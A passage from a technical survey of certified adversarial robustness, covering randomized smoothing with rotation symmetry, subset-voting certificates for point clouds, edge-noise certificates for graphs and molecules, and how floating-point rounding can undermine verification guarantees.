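| Weighted frame, 1 sampled ordering | 74.2% |
| Weighted frame, 25 sampled orderings | 88.7% |
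| All orderings equally likely, 25 samples | 22.6% |

*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) also blames discontinuity for the weak performance of some canonical-pose methods.

A smoothing certificate remains valid when the base model has jumps, because its proof does not require the base model to be continuous. The smoothed model's class probabilities still change gradually across these jumps. Near a jump, however, noisy copies of the input fall on both sides and reach the network in different poses. If the network labels these poses differently, the vote is closer and the certified radius shrinks.

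How often this happens depends on the shape. In a cloud of 1,024 points whose coordinates have variance 0.10 along one principal axis and 0.05 along another, noise with σ = 0.2 typically turns these axes by about 3 degrees, which should do little harm. If the second variance is 0.097, as for a nearly round vase, the same noise can turn them by tens of degrees, and the network has to recognize the vase in many poses after all.

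### Rotating each noisy copy at random

Smoothing already runs the network thousands of times, so each run can use a different orientation at no extra cost. The argument that this gives exact symmetry and a valid certificate is a derivation from known results, not a theorem quoted from a paper. The procedure changes ordinary smoothing as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise E and, independently, a uniformly random rotation Q.
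2. Run the network h on the rotated noisy copy Q • (X + E).
3. Apply Q⁻¹ to the output. Labels stay as they are.
4. Aggregate the outputs as usual.

Now rotate the input by a fixed R. With Q′ = QR and E′ = R⁻¹ • E, each output becomes

Q⁻¹ • h( Q • (R • X + E) ) = R • Q′⁻¹ • h( Q′ • (X + E′) )

Q′ is again a uniformly random rotation, E′ has the same distribution as E, and the two are independent. The outputs for the rotated input therefore have the same distribution as the original outputs rotated by R. With any aggregation rule that respects rotations, the smoothed model is exactly rotation-equivariant, even if h has no symmetry. Shen and colleagues rely on a special case, namely that the average of the rotated-back predictions over all rotations is exactly equivariant.

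The Gaussian certificate also still holds. Its proof compares the noise around X with the noise around X′. The random rotation Q has the same distribution in both cases and is independent of the noise, so it cancels from the density ratio. The worst case is still a half-space, and the radius is still σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is now the probability of the top class over both noise and rotations. Each copy contributes one independent vote, as the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. By Proposition 2, the radius covers perturbed clouds in any orientation. If the procedure also centers each noisy copy and the network ignores the order of the points, the radius holds in registration distance.

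The rotations must be uniform. One way to sample them is to draw four independent standard normal numbers, scale the vector they form to length one, and use it as a quaternion. Drawing three rotation angles uniformly instead favors some orientations and breaks the symmetry.

The network loses accuracy because it now has to work in every orientation. Lawrence and colleagues found that on ModelNet40, a network trained only on original orientations mostly fails on rotated objects, while one trained on rotated copies is less accurate on the original test set.

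The certified radius can also shrink. Suppose a network classifies noisy copies of an object correctly with probability 0.95 in 90% of orientations and 0.30 in the rest. Averaging over all orientations gives a probability of 0.885, so at σ = 0.2 the radius is 0.24, compared with 0.33 for a favorable orientation alone. However, the averaged model also labels the object correctly in the unfavorable orientations.

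For forces, the choice of aggregation rule matters more here than for exactly equivariant models. The rotated-back predictions differ by the equivariance error even without noise. Center smoothing has to enclose this spread, so its bound δ cannot fall much below the typical equivariance error, however small ε is. At the noise levels of the MD17 experiments, this error could easily dominate the bound. The variance-based bound for the mean goes to zero with ε, although the variance now includes the equivariance error. With a variance of 0.01 and ε = σ/10, the bound is 0.01. The mean also keeps forces conservative if the network derives them from an energy, because averaging the rotated-back forces gives the same result as averaging the energy over rotations and then differentiating.

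The derivation also works for random reorderings, but an order-dependent network performs poorly on them, as the last row of the digit table shows. It is better to build invariance to reordering into the network, for example by pooling over the points.

### Adding noise to the transformation itself

Full rotation symmetry is sometimes too strong a requirement, for example when a robot sees only upright furniture that may be tilted slightly. Randomizing only the parameters of the transformation, such as the rotation angle, gives a narrower guarantee. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) developed this method for images in *TSS*.

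For rotations about a fixed axis, the proof is the usual one in a single dimension. The attacker turns the input by α, and the smoothing turns it further by a random angle with mean zero and standard deviation s. The two angles add up, so the attack merely shifts a one-dimensional Gaussian by α. The prediction cannot change if

|α| < s·Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 10 degrees and p = 0.9, the certificate covers rotations of up to 12.8 degrees in either direction. Only the angle changes here, whereas coordinate noise would have to cover the whole distance that the points move.

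Rotating an image is harder because each rotation interpolates between pixels, so two successive rotations don't produce quite the same image as one rotation by the combined angle. The method samples many angles and bounds the interpolation error between them. On ImageNet, it achieved 30.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

Transforming a point cloud requires no interpolation. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) applied the approach to rotations, shears and twists of point clouds. For twists of up to 20 degrees about the vertical axis, certified accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for the verifier of Lorenz and colleagues, whose proofs have no failure probability. Rotations about arbitrary axes do not simply add, so they require a more elaborate sampling procedure, which gave a certified accuracy of 69.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees about any axis.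 *3DeformRS*, also from 2022, applies the same principle to other spatial deformations of point clouds.

These certificates cover only the chosen range of transformations. A model certified for rotations up to 10 degrees may change its prediction at 11, which makes little sense for a molecule. The certificates also do not cover arbitrary movements of individual points, unless the smoothing adds noise to the coordinates too.

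For a fixed axis, the two kinds of noise combine neatly. Suppose the smoothing first turns the cloud by a random angle and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the points by Δ and then turns the cloud by α, the attack shifts the angle and the coordinates of one joint Gaussian. The prediction is safe if

√( (α/s)² + (‖Δ‖/σ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 10 degrees, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, this covers a turn of 8 degrees together with point movements of 0.20. As s grows, the total angle becomes almost uniform and α drops out of the condition, which gives the random-rotation method for a single axis.

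Tapering, which makes an object narrower toward one end, needs a different approach because one taper followed by another is not itself a taper. Chu and colleagues add ordinary noise to the point coordinates and certify a grid of taper strengths, spaced closely enough for the certified radii to cover the gaps. With 1,024 points, strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, and a certified radius of 0.25 at every grid value, covering the range requires 32 steps. Any radius left over after covering the gaps also covers additional point movements.

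### Built-in symmetry and resistance to attacks

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks. It is less clear whether the symmetry also helps against other perturbations.

Schuchardt and Günnemann describe two studies in which training image classifiers to resist small pixel changes made them less robust to transformations such as rotation, and vice versa. This suggests a trade-off, but neither study tested networks with built-in invariance.

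*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* did test such networks with two standard attacks. FGSM changes all pixels in one step that follows the gradient of the loss, and PGD repeats smaller steps. On CIFAR-10 at attack strength 0.01, a ten-layer network built entirely from equivariant layers and not trained on attacked images kept 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 65.0% under PGD. Networks with an equivariant branch beside an ordinary one also beat the ordinary network. But at higher attack strengths, two other designs with equivariant layers fell below 15% under FGSM and almost to zero under PGD.

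Results on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions were just as uneven. The table gives averages over 19 corruptions at attack strength 0.01.

| Network | Average performance |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.3% |
| Ordinary and rotation branches | 13.6% |
| Ordinary, rotation and scale branches | 3.0% |
| The same three branches with learned weights | 3.0% |
| Rotation layer followed by ordinary layers | 2.8% |

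The design with three unweighted branches had been the most robust of these five on uncorrupted images. Where and how a network uses equivariant layers evidently matters at least as much as whether it has them. The MD17 certificates also suggest this, since SchNet and SphereNet both respect rotations exactly but their bounds differ by more than a factor of ten.

A rotation-equivariant model can still depend on fragile features that rotation leaves unchanged. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) traces the weakness of one such image classifier partly to averages over rings around the image center. An attacker can shift these averages with small pixel changes. Removing this information made the model more robust to attacks developed on several other models and preserved accuracy on clean images better than training on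 attacked images did.

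## Certifying against added, removed or replaced points, atoms and bonds

The certificates described so far for point clouds and molecules assume that an attacker only moves points. But a laser scanner can also miss points or record extra ones, and a database can list a nitrogen atom as carbon. Smoothing with Gaussian noise on the coordinates does not certify against these changes.

The Gaussian proof compares noise around X with noise around X′. If X has 1,024 rows and X′ has 1,025, the Frobenius distance between them is undefined, and no noisy copy of one can equal a noisy copy of the other. Changing an atom's element doesn't change the coordinates, so the Frobenius distance is zero, but the certificate doesn't cover the change because it holds only for a fixed list of elements. Schuchardt and colleagues keep this list constant in their MD17 experiments.

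### Voting over random subsets

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) replaces the noise with random subsampling. It classifies 10,000 random subsets of the cloud, each made of k of the n points drawn without replacement, and returns the most common label. Modified points can affect only the subsets that contain them.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an attacker modifies r points, the share of subsets with at least one modified point is

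u = 1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k)

In the worst case, all of these subsets switch from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction is safe if p_A − u > p_B + u, where p_A is a lower bound on the winner's probability and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Adding or deleting points has less effect, because an added point leaves the original subsets intact and a deleted point creates no new ones. For 2,048 points and k = 16, the conditions are as follows.

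| Attack on r points | Lead p_A − p_B must exceed | For r = 30 | Largest certifiable r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified | 2·(1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k)) | 0.42 | 86 |
| Added | C(n+r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 | 0.26 | 90 |
| Deleted | 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k) | 0.21 | about 630 |

The last column assumes that all 10,000 subsets agree, so no base model can do better with these settings.

On ModelNet40, PointGuard reached 69.7% certified accuracy against 30 arbitrarily modified points. An existing attack of that size reduced the accuracy of an undefended PointNet to 0%. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5 also had a certified accuracy of 0%, which was unavoidable because even a unanimous vote gives a Gaussian radius of only about 1.6. PointGuard lets a modified point move anywhere in a cube whose diagonal is 3.46, so that radius is too small to cover even one point moving across the cube.

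Using small subsets lowers accuracy. *EPiC* (2023) retrained a DGCNN on random subsets of 16 points and measured 80.5% accuracy on them, compared with about 90% for the same type of network under weak Gaussian noise. Larger subsets are easier to classify but more likely to contain a modified point.

Subsampling also has the opposite weakness from Gaussian noise, since it works poorly against small shifts of many points. If sensor error shifts all 2,048 points slightly, all of them count as modified. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to subset methods and present their own certificate as the first for small shifts of all points, although Schuchardt and colleagues had certified such shifts two years earlier.

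### Subsampling keeps both symmetries

Uniform subsampling preserves invariance to rotations, translations and reorderings. Write the choice of k rows as a matrix S with k rows and n columns, where each row has a single 1 and no column has more than one. For a rotation R and a translation t,

S(XRᵀ + 1tᵀ) = (SX)Rᵀ + 1tᵀ

so rotating the cloud and then choosing points gives the same subset as choosing first and then rotating. If the base model is invariant to rotations and translations, every vote stays the same. For a reordering P, the subset becomes SPX. If all ordered selections are equally likely, SP has the same distribution as S, so the vote probabilities do not change. This holds even for a base model that depends on the order of its inputs, provided that the sampler shuffles the chosen rows.

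Rotating two clouds together does not change the number of modified points between them. By Proposition 2, a certificate for 30 modified points therefore also covers an attacker who modifies 30 points and then rotates the whole cloud, even though every coordinate has changed.

As with Gaussian smoothing, rescaling the whole cloud before drawing subsets can invalidate the guarantee, because one distant added point would change every subset. Centering and rescaling each subset after drawing it avoids this.

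### A deterministic vote

PointGuard's certificate can fail with a small probability, because it estimates the vote from samples. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids sampling. It writes each point's coordinates as a string, hashes the string with MD5, and uses the result to assign the point to one of m groups. A classifier labels every nonempty group, and PointCert predicts the most common label.

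Adding or deleting a point changes one group. Modifying a point can change two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. If the winner has M_A votes and the runner-up M_B, the certified number of points is

(M_A − M_B) / (2τ), rounded down

where τ is 1 for additions or deletions and 2 for modifications. If a tie would go to the runner-up, one first subtracts 1 from the lead. With 400 groups, a vote of 320 to 40 withstands up to 140 added points or 70 modified ones. Both this bound and PointGuard's are tight, in the sense that nothing larger follows from the votes without further knowledge of the base model.

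On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert certified 79% of predictions as correct against 50 perturbed points, and PointGuard certified none. Zhang and colleagues ran PointGuard with subsets of 256 points, a size they chose to give both methods similar accuracy without an attack. At that size, 73% of subsets contain at least one of 50 modified points, so PointGuard cannot certify any prediction, whatever the base model. Subsets of 16 points could in principle withstand more than 400 modifications, but with lower accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that PointCert has a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at one accuracy level, and it shows a hard limit for PointGuard only with subsets of 256 points.

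PointCert's certificate does not extend to rotated clouds, a drawback for symmetric tasks that PointGuard does not have. The hash does not depend on the order of the points, but a rotation changes almost every coordinate and so reassigns almost every point. The groups in the rotated cloud are therefore new subsets, and even a rotation-invariant base model may label them differently.

Hashing each point's distance from a fixed origin would preserve the groups under rotations about that origin, apart from rounding errors. Using the distance from the cloud's center would also preserve them under translations, but adding one point would move the center and could change the group of every existing point.

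### Adding and deleting edges at different rates

A molecule can also be described as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Its adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two atoms share a bond and a 0 elsewhere. The simplest noise flips each entry with the same small probability, but this adds too many false edges to a sparse graph. In Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, each paper has about six links on average, and flipping 1% of all entries would add about 28 random links to each.

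*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses noise that deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with a much smaller probability p₊.

The proof follows the same budgeting argument as for Gaussian noise. Only the entries that the attacker changed matter, because the noise affects all others identically in the original and attacked graphs. If the attacker adds r_a edges and deletes r_d, one can group the noisy graphs by how many of these r_a + r_d entries differ from the original graph. All noisy graphs in a group have the same ratio between their probabilities under the original and attacked graphs. Finding the worst-case model therefore requires considering only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is. On ImageNet images treated as discrete data, this grouping cut the time to compute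 the certificate from four days to 2.5 milliseconds.

The two rates make some attacks much easier to certify than others. With p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8, the top class needs at least the following probability.

| Edges changed | All deleted | All added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99997 |

The noise deletes most edges, so a missing edge is weak evidence of an attack. But an edge the attacker adds survives in 20% of noisy copies, while the noise alone would create it in only 0.1%. A worst-case model can use such edges to recognize the attacked graph.

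Using two rates still helps against both kinds of attack. In an experiment on the words that describe each paper in Cora-ML, a single flip rate of 0.1 certified about 2.0 added or deleted words on average. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.8, the averages rose to 4.9 added or 12.7 deleted words.

Bojchevski and colleagues also certified a high share of predictions on MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They set p₊ to 0.2 and p₋ to 0.4. For a molecule such as ethanol, with nine atoms and eight bonds, this noise would on average add between five and six false bonds and delete about three real ones. Most noisy copies are therefore not possible molecules, but the base model still has to learn to classify them.

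### From flipped edges to graph edit distance

The number of flipped edges between two graphs depends on how their nodes are numbered. In a chain of three atoms, the bonds are 1–2 and 1–3 if atom 1 is in the middle, but 1–2 and 2–3 if atom 2 is. The two adjacency matrices differ by one deleted and one added edge, even though they describe the same graph.

Relabeling the nodes turns A into PAPᵀ. The action-induced distance is therefore the smallest number of edges in which A and PA′Pᵀ differ, over all permutations P. This is the graph edit distance for a fixed set of nodes, and deciding whether it is below a given value is NP-hard.

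The certificate does not require computing the graph edit distance. The noise uses the same two rates for every pair of nodes, so relabeling a graph and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then relabeling. Most graph neural networks are equivariant to relabeling, and a majority vote for each node preserves this. By Proposition 2, a certificate for up to a given number of flipped edges then also holds for graph edit distances up to that number. For molecules, the permutation must also reorder the element types along with the atoms.

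Schuchardt and colleagues let the user assign different costs to insertions and deletions. An attack must then satisfy

c₊ · (edges added) + c₋ · (edges deleted) ≤ ε

They tested this on Cora-ML with a two-layer graph convolutional network that predicts each paper's topic, using the rates p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.8. With the budget ε fixed, counting each insertion more heavily against the budget substantially increased certified accuracy, while doing the same for deletions had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that insertions are much more effective than deletions at changing predictions, in line with earlier attacks.

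The noise rates alone would produce much of this pattern, because the p required for certification doesn't depend on the network. With ε = 4 and both costs at 1, the hardest attack to certify is four insertions, which requires p = 0.997. Raising the insertion cost to 4 allows only one insertion or four deletions, so p = 0.79 is enough. Raising the deletion cost to 4 instead still allows four insertions, so the requirement remains 0.997.

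A certificate that doesn't use noise gives better evidence. Schuchardt and colleagues extended five existing methods that bound a graph network's outputs layer by layer, so that they also allow different costs. They used one of these methods to certify robustness to changes in the papers' words, and again found that the cost of insertions mattered more. This suggests that the weakness is in the network itself, though the result is for words rather than edges.

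### Changing positions and discrete features together

A realistic attack may combine several kinds of change. For graphs, Bojchevski and colleagues certify against changes to edges and binary node features together, using separate noise rates for each. On Cora-ML, the joint guarantees were only slightly weaker than the separate ones.

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, consider an attacker who controls at most r rows of a matrix, such as r points of a cloud, and changes them by at most ε in total. The method selects each row independently with probability s, adds noise only to the selected rows, and marks them in an extra column. If the noise misses even one attacked row, that row reveals whether the input is the original. The worst-case model can therefore use up part of its required probability p on these copies, whose share is Δ = 1 − sʳ.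 With Gaussian noise, the prediction is safe if

ε < σ · [ Φ⁻¹( (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ) ) − Φ⁻¹( 1/(2(1 − Δ)) ) ]

If s = 1, this is the ordinary radius. With s = 0.85, r = 3 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.50σ, compared with 1.64σ when every row is noisy. The method therefore helps only if leaving some rows clean raises p or allows a much larger σ. On CIFAR-10, it gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than either adding noise to all pixels or masking whole pixels. Regardless of the base model, nothing is certifiable once sʳ falls to 1/2 or below, which for s = 0.85 happens at five rows.

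This scheme preserves rotations and reorderings because it selects every row with the same probability and its noise has no preferred direction. However, Scholten and colleagues certify either continuous or discrete features, and the number of rows stays fixed.

For atoms, one can combine two of the known bounds, though this combination is derived here rather than quoted as a theorem. The smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the positions and, independently with probability f, replaces each atom's element with a random other element. Bojchevski and colleagues provide the bound for categorical features such as elements. With five possible elements, certifying one changed element requires p above 0.917 at f = 0.4 and above 0.986 at f = 0.1.

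Suppose p = 0.97, f = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. Changing one element can lower the top class's probability to as little as 0.82. Applying the Gaussian bound to this value gives a radius of 0.2·Φ⁻¹(0.82) = 0.18, compared with 0.38 if the elements are fixed. The certificate covers one wrong element together with movements of up to 0.18. Both kinds of noise treat all atoms and directions alike, so if the base model is invariant, the smoothed model is too.

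The same two steps work for point clouds, with Gaussian noise added to each random subset. For 2,048 points, subsets of k = 16 and noise of σ = 0.2, replacing 30 points lowers the top class's probability from p = 0.97 to no less than 0.76. The prediction is then still certified against small shifts of all the points, within a radius of 0.14. Subsampling is much less useful for small molecules. Certifying against a change to even one atom out of 20 requires that fewer than half of the subsets contain that atom, so each subset can have at most nine atoms.

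Adding noise to elements and bonds often produces impossible molecules, such as one with a six-bonded carbon atom. Discarding these copies before the vote can invalidate the certificate, as it can with Gaussian noise. Khilji and colleagues point out that repairing them with a fixed rule keeps the certificate valid. Like a denoiser, though, the rule must respect the symmetry for the certificate to cover relabeled or rotated molecules.

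## Judging what a certificate promises

For an object scaled to fit inside a ball of radius one, a certified radius of 0.64 allows a single point to move far, but many points to move only slightly. If k points each move by a distance s, the Frobenius distance is s·√k, so a radius r lets each of them move by r/√k. Multiplying this by the radius in centimeters of the ball that enclosed the object before scaling gives the distance in centimeters. The last column lists this distance for a chair whose points lie within 50 cm of its center.

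| Points that move | Each may move, r = 0.26 | Each may move, r = 0.64 | On the chair, r = 0.64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 32 cm |
| 16 | 0.065 | 0.16 | 8 cm |
| 256 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 2 cm |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 1 cm |

Scanner noise affects all points at once. If every coordinate has an independent error with standard deviation s, the errors of 1,024 points have a Frobenius norm of about 55.4s. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers nearly all such noise when s is at most 0.011, which is 5.5 mm on the chair.

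Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for attackers whose limit differs from the certified one. If the attacker may change every coordinate, a Euclidean radius r in d dimensions guarantees robustness only to changes of up to r/√d per coordinate. For 3,072 coordinates and r = 0.64, this limit is 0.0115.

The division by √N also limits what smoothing can achieve on large clouds. Allowing all 1,024 points to move by 0.1, or 5 cm on the chair, would require a radius of 3.2. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agreed, this would take σ = 1, and noise of that size typically moves a point by 1.7, which is more than the object's own radius. With 64 points, σ = 0.25 would be enough. A denser scan of the same chair therefore gets a smaller tolerance per point, unless the model can withstand noise that grows with √N. Other kinds of noise may not help much, because this curse of dimensionality affects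 smoothing with a large family of noise distributions (Wu et al., 2021, cited by Schuchardt et al.).

### How small two femtometers is

The main MD17 experiment certified forces against perturbations of up to 2 fm, or 0.00002 Å. Within that limit, two bonded atoms moving apart can lengthen their bond by up to 0.000028 Å.

Heat alone changes bond lengths far more than the certified change. In classical physics, the mean squared stretch of a bond is the thermal energy divided by the bond's force constant. At room temperature the thermal energy is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so the length of a stiff bond with a force constant of 1,000 kcal/mol/Å² varies by about 0.024 Å, roughly 860 times the certified change. Softer bonds vary more, and quantum effects add to the motion.

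Measurement errors are also much larger than the certified perturbations. Routine crystal structures determine bond lengths to within a few thousandths of an ångström, about a hundred times the certified change. Even saving a molecule to a file can move it further than the certified radius. The widely used PDB format keeps three decimals, and rounding ethanol's 27 coordinates to that precision typically moves the molecule by 0.0015 Å, or 150 fm. With σ = 100 fm, the certificate would cover perturbations on this scale, but its bounds on the forces would then probably exceed the model's test error.

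Errors from earlier simulation steps fit the certified range better. Suppose the predicted force on a carbon atom is off by 0.5 kcal/mol/Å, within the range of DimeNet++'s average test errors. After one time step of half a femtosecond, the atom is 0.2 fm from where it should be. If the force error persists, the displacement grows with the square of the number of steps and reaches 2 fm after three. A hydrogen atom has a twelfth of the mass, so it is off by 2.6 fm after one step.

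The certificate therefore covers the effect of such errors on at most the next few force predictions, but a simulation can run for millions of steps. Certifying each new configuration does not solve this problem, because each certificate is centered on the configuration the simulation has reached, not the one it should have reached.

This assessment would change if the reported unit of the noise were wrong. If the noise had been 1 picometer, a thousand times larger, stretching one stiff bond in ethanol within the certified range would change the average force per atom by about 6 kcal/mol/Å. The reported bound for SchNet is 0.04, which no reasonably accurate model could meet at that noise level. This supports the reported value of 1 femtometer. Schuchardt and colleagues link their code from the project page, and it could confirm the unit, since σ should appear there as 0.00001 with coordinates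 in ångströms.

### What the proof covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model. If a company certifies a classifier using 10,000 noisy copies per input and then deploys the base network alone to save time, its product has no guarantee.

The base model must also process each noisy copy independently of the others. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. Certification would finish long before the switch, with every vote going to the first class. A network that keeps adapting to incoming data could violate independence less obviously.

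The vote must also count every copy. In an example by Khilji and colleagues, a system discards nine out of ten copies, so a label with 90% of the remaining votes has votes from only 9% of all copies.

For forces, the certificate limits how much a prediction changes, not how wrong it is. By the triangle inequality,

error at X′ ≤ error at X + δ + change in the true forces

If the original prediction is off by 0.5 kcal/mol/Å, a bound of δ = 0.1 limits how much a perturbation can increase that error but does not reduce it. Certified accuracy for classifiers also measures correctness, because the test inputs are labeled. New inputs to a deployed classifier have no labels, so their certificates show only that the predicted class is stable.

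### How many certificates may be wrong

With α = 0.001, up to 2.5 of the 2,468 ModelNet40 certificates may be invalid on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is invalid can be as high as 92%. This hardly affects a certified accuracy curve, since 2.5 clouds are 0.1% of the test set, but it matters to someone who relies on the certificate for a particular cloud.

Each force certificate has a 1% failure probability, so up to 10 of a molecule's 1,000 configurations may have an invalid bound for a given perturbation. Dividing both parts of the failure probability by 1,000 would give 99% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold, again for one perturbed version of each configuration. This would reduce the largest certifiable perturbation only from 2.0σ to 1.8σ.

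These averages still hold if all inputs share the same noise. Voráček and Hein draw 100,000 noise samples once and use them for every image, which reduces their method's time per CIFAR-10 image from 31.7 to 9.9 seconds. Each certificate has the same failure probability as before, but the errors are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of samples can invalidate many certificates.

### Rounding errors in the noise

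The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits.

The most serious problem for smoothing is that when a computer adds noise to a number a and rounds the sum, some floating-point values can never result. Voráček and Hein use this to build a base model that recognizes noisy copies of a. The model subtracts a from its input, adds a again, and returns class 1 if this restores the input exactly.

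For a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies pass this test. For the input 0, only 46% pass, so the majority vote returns the other class. The ordinary procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, although the input 0 is only 0.82 away.

The certificate depends on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping, as they do in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, this overlap can almost vanish for high-dimensional inputs. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in each color value, yet the probability that a noisy copy of the first is also a possible noisy copy of the second is at most about 2 in 10 million. They also construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, even though every one has an adversarial example within distance 1.

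Such a classifier is unlikely to arise by accident, but a dishonest vendor could build one to pass an audit. The fix is to round the noisy input to a fixed grid and draw the rounded values directly, using random integers and exactly computed probabilities. The rounding then counts as part of the base model, so the ordinary certificate applies. In the counterexample, the radius shrinks to 0.6, which no longer reaches 0. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy changes by at most one percentage point.

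Point clouds need an extra step because their coordinates do not start on a grid. One can round the clean cloud first and subtract the distance this moves it from the certified radius. With 1,024 points and a grid spacing of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.028. (Voráček and Hein give 0.055 for the same number of coordinates, twice what their formula yields.)

This repair preserves invariance to reordering, but rounding to a grid generally breaks rotation invariance, so the radius holds in correspondence distance but not in registration distance. Applying one of the random rotations described earlier to each noisy copy before rounding makes the smoothed model rotation-invariant for any grid. Sampling the rounded values then takes longer, because each rotated copy needs its own probabilities.

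On MD17, 32-bit precision is probably enough for the certificates, even though the noise is very small. For coordinates between 2 and 4 Å, neighboring 32-bit numbers are 0.00000024 Å apart, so noise with σ = 0.00001 Å spans only about 42 rounding steps. Between 4 and 8 Å, it spans about 21. Rounding one coordinate changes the force along a stiff bond by about 0.0001 kcal/mol/Å, far less than the certified bounds. The counterexample above also requires noise about as large as the coordinate itself, which occurs here only for coordinates very close to zero.

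Repeating part of the certification in 64-bit arithmetic, where σ is about 20 billion times the spacing between neighboring numbers, would show whether rounding affects the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.002 Å apart. Rounding would make every noisy copy of such a coordinate identical to the original, and the procedure could report δ = 0 for that reason.

### Rounding errors in the network

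Verifiers that trace perturbations through the layers usually prove a statement about the network in exact arithmetic. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for counterexamples at the edge of the certified region. They found perturbations that changed an ordinary three-layer digit classifier's prediction on 9,671 images. For 1,531 of these images, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified the classifier as robust to perturbations of the size that changed the prediction.

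Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not always protect against rounding errors. Jin and colleagues construct a linear classifier for which even a margin of 0.1 is too small. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value. With interval arithmetic, none of their attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded.

Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. Voráček and Hein point out that the attack apparently compares plain majority votes without confidence bounds and tries many candidates, so it will sometimes succeed because of random sampling error. This objection is convincing, so the 21% figure is weak evidence of a rounding problem.

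How much rounding matters depends on who trained the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier whose code is formally verified. The certifier bounds how fast a network's outputs can change with its input. For three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none for test images at the usual radii.

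Murray then added a constant of one million to the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered network kept 98.3% accuracy, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of certificates were false. Murray repairs the certificate by bounding the rounding error over the whole certified ball, which takes milliseconds per input. The method covers networks of fully connected layers, so it does not yet apply to most equivariant models.

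The result of a computation can also depend on the order of its steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use such differences to build networks that behave normally in one computing environment and maliciously in another. None of the verifiers they tested detected this.

Smoothing has an advantage in handling the network's rounding errors. Its votes come from running the actual code, so those errors are part of the base model. This holds only if certification and deployment use the same software, precision and hardware.

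Rounding also makes built-in symmetries slightly inexact. The maximum of a set of numbers does not depend on their order, but a floating-point sum can, and rotating a cloud rounds nearly every coordinate. Suppose rounding changes the label of at most a share η of the noisy copies, both at X and at the perturbed input. An exact model would then have a top-class probability of at least p − η at X, and the real model's vote at X′ could be lower than the exact model's by another η. The radius becomes

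σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p − η) − Φ⁻¹(1/2 + η) )

For σ = 0.2, p = 0.9 and η = 0.001, this lowers the radius from 0.256 to 0.255. One can estimate η at X by comparing 32-bit with 64-bit predictions, but must still assume its value at all perturbed inputs.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. An input that has already been attacked can still receive a certificate, so they regard the absence of a certificate as the only reliable warning that current methods give. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other defenses, a risk they call security theater.

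Publishing certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.25 knows that searching closer to the input is pointless and can start farther out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree that it can help, but say an overstated guarantee may divert effort from more helpful measures. The second is that current certificates are research tools for experts, who can be expected to know the limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that experts also need a clear account of those limits, and that less technical users will eventually rely on the same claims.

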